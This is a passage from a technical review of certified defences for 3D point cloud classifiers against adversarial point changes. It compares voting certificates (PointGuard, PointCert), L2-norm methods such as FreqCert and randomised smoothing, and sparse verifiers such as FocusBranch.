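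Guarantees based on voting depend more on the share of points changed than on the number. Sixteen random points show about as much of a chair whether they come from a cloud of 1,024 or 2,048, so the votes should split similarly. PointGuard's 69.7% at 30 moved points would then correspond to about 15 moved points in a cloud of 1,024. PointCert would have only about 41 parts if each still held 25 points, and its 50 certified changes would fall to about five. At the cloud size used in most attack experiments, both guarantees would fall well short of 34 points for most objects.

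SCP's counts do not show that it would defeat either method, because they apply to classifiers that process the whole cloud at once. An attack on a voting classifier has to change the labels of many separate parts. Zhang and colleagues adapted existing attacks to both voting methods, and accuracy under these attacks stayed above the certified values. The minimum number of points needed to fool a voting classifier lies between the certified number and the number changed by the best attack so far.

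Denser clouds improve the robustness of a vote over subsamples more than that of PointNet's max pooling. With subsamples of 16 points, PointGuard can certify at most 42 moved points in a cloud of 1,024 and about 420 in a cloud of 10,000.

### Later certificates

Some certificates limit the total L2 norm of the displacements instead of the number of moved points. A certified radius of $B$ covers $K$ points that each move by up to $B/\sqrt K$. Such a radius is almost useless against unlimited moves. Liu and colleagues allow a point to cross a cube with sides of length 2, a distance of up to 3.46, so certifying even one freely moved point would require a radius of 3.46. Certifying 30 such points would require a radius of 19.

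*Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (Zhou, Wang and Chen, 2025) combines an L2 limit with voting. Its method, FreqCert, links neighbouring points into a graph and assigns each point a dominant frequency, which describes how quickly a pattern varies across the graph. It then draws 32 overlapping groups of 128 points, each favouring a different range of frequencies, and takes a majority vote. The paper reports certified objects up to a radius of 0.12, enough for 36 points to move by 0.02 each.

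The printed proof does not establish this guarantee. Its reasoning is that a small change leaves every point in its original group, so the group's label stays the same. But some points in the group have moved, and a classifier's output can change when the coordinates change. One step also relies on $2x+x^2<x/2$ for small positive $x$, which is false for every positive $x$.

Point clouds had an L2 certificate before FreqCert, although Zhou and colleagues suggest otherwise. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023) used randomised smoothing, which repeatedly adds Gaussian noise to every coordinate and takes the most common prediction. On ModelNet40, it certified changes of up to 0.8, measured after matching the two clouds' points as closely as possible. Zhou and colleagues report that smoothing certified nothing beyond 0.02, but they added noise with a standard deviation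 of 0.5, whereas the 2023 paper used 0.05 to 0.25. A radius of 0.8 would cover SCP's average L2 norm of 0.521 on PointNet if the objects have the same scale.

Another approach is to analyse the network directly, without voting. *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) did this for several PointNets, one of which takes only 16 points as input. It allowed every coordinate to change by at most 0.005, so its guarantees cover dense attacks with very small perturbations.

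Direct analysis of sparse changes has advanced furthest on images. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) proves that no change to any five pixels can alter a network's label. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has about $2.4\times10^{12}$ sets of five, too many to check separately. FocusBranch replaces the network with a simpler linear function that never overstates the correct label's lead. The largest effect of changing five pixels is then easy to calculate as the sum of the five largest single-pixel effects. If this bound is too loose to prove the label safe, the method divides the sets of pixels into smaller families and tries again, then solves the remaining cases exactly.

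When up to five pixels could change, FocusBranch verified 87.2% of the candidate images on fully connected networks and 85.9% on convolutional ones, compared with 42.5% and 61.4% for the best earlier method. It took an average of 75 seconds on fully connected networks and 151 seconds on convolutional ones. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks* (2025) improved the bounds in a similar verifier and made it about three times faster on its hardest tests.

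Neither paper tests point clouds. A cloud of 1,024 points has about $9\times10^{12}$ sets of five points, only four times as many as the image has. But five is far fewer than the 34 points that SCP changed. Voting has also spread to other kinds of data, and *AGNNCert* (2025) uses it to protect graph classifiers against changes to nodes and edges. None of these later methods increases the number of freely moved points that a certificate covers on a point cloud.
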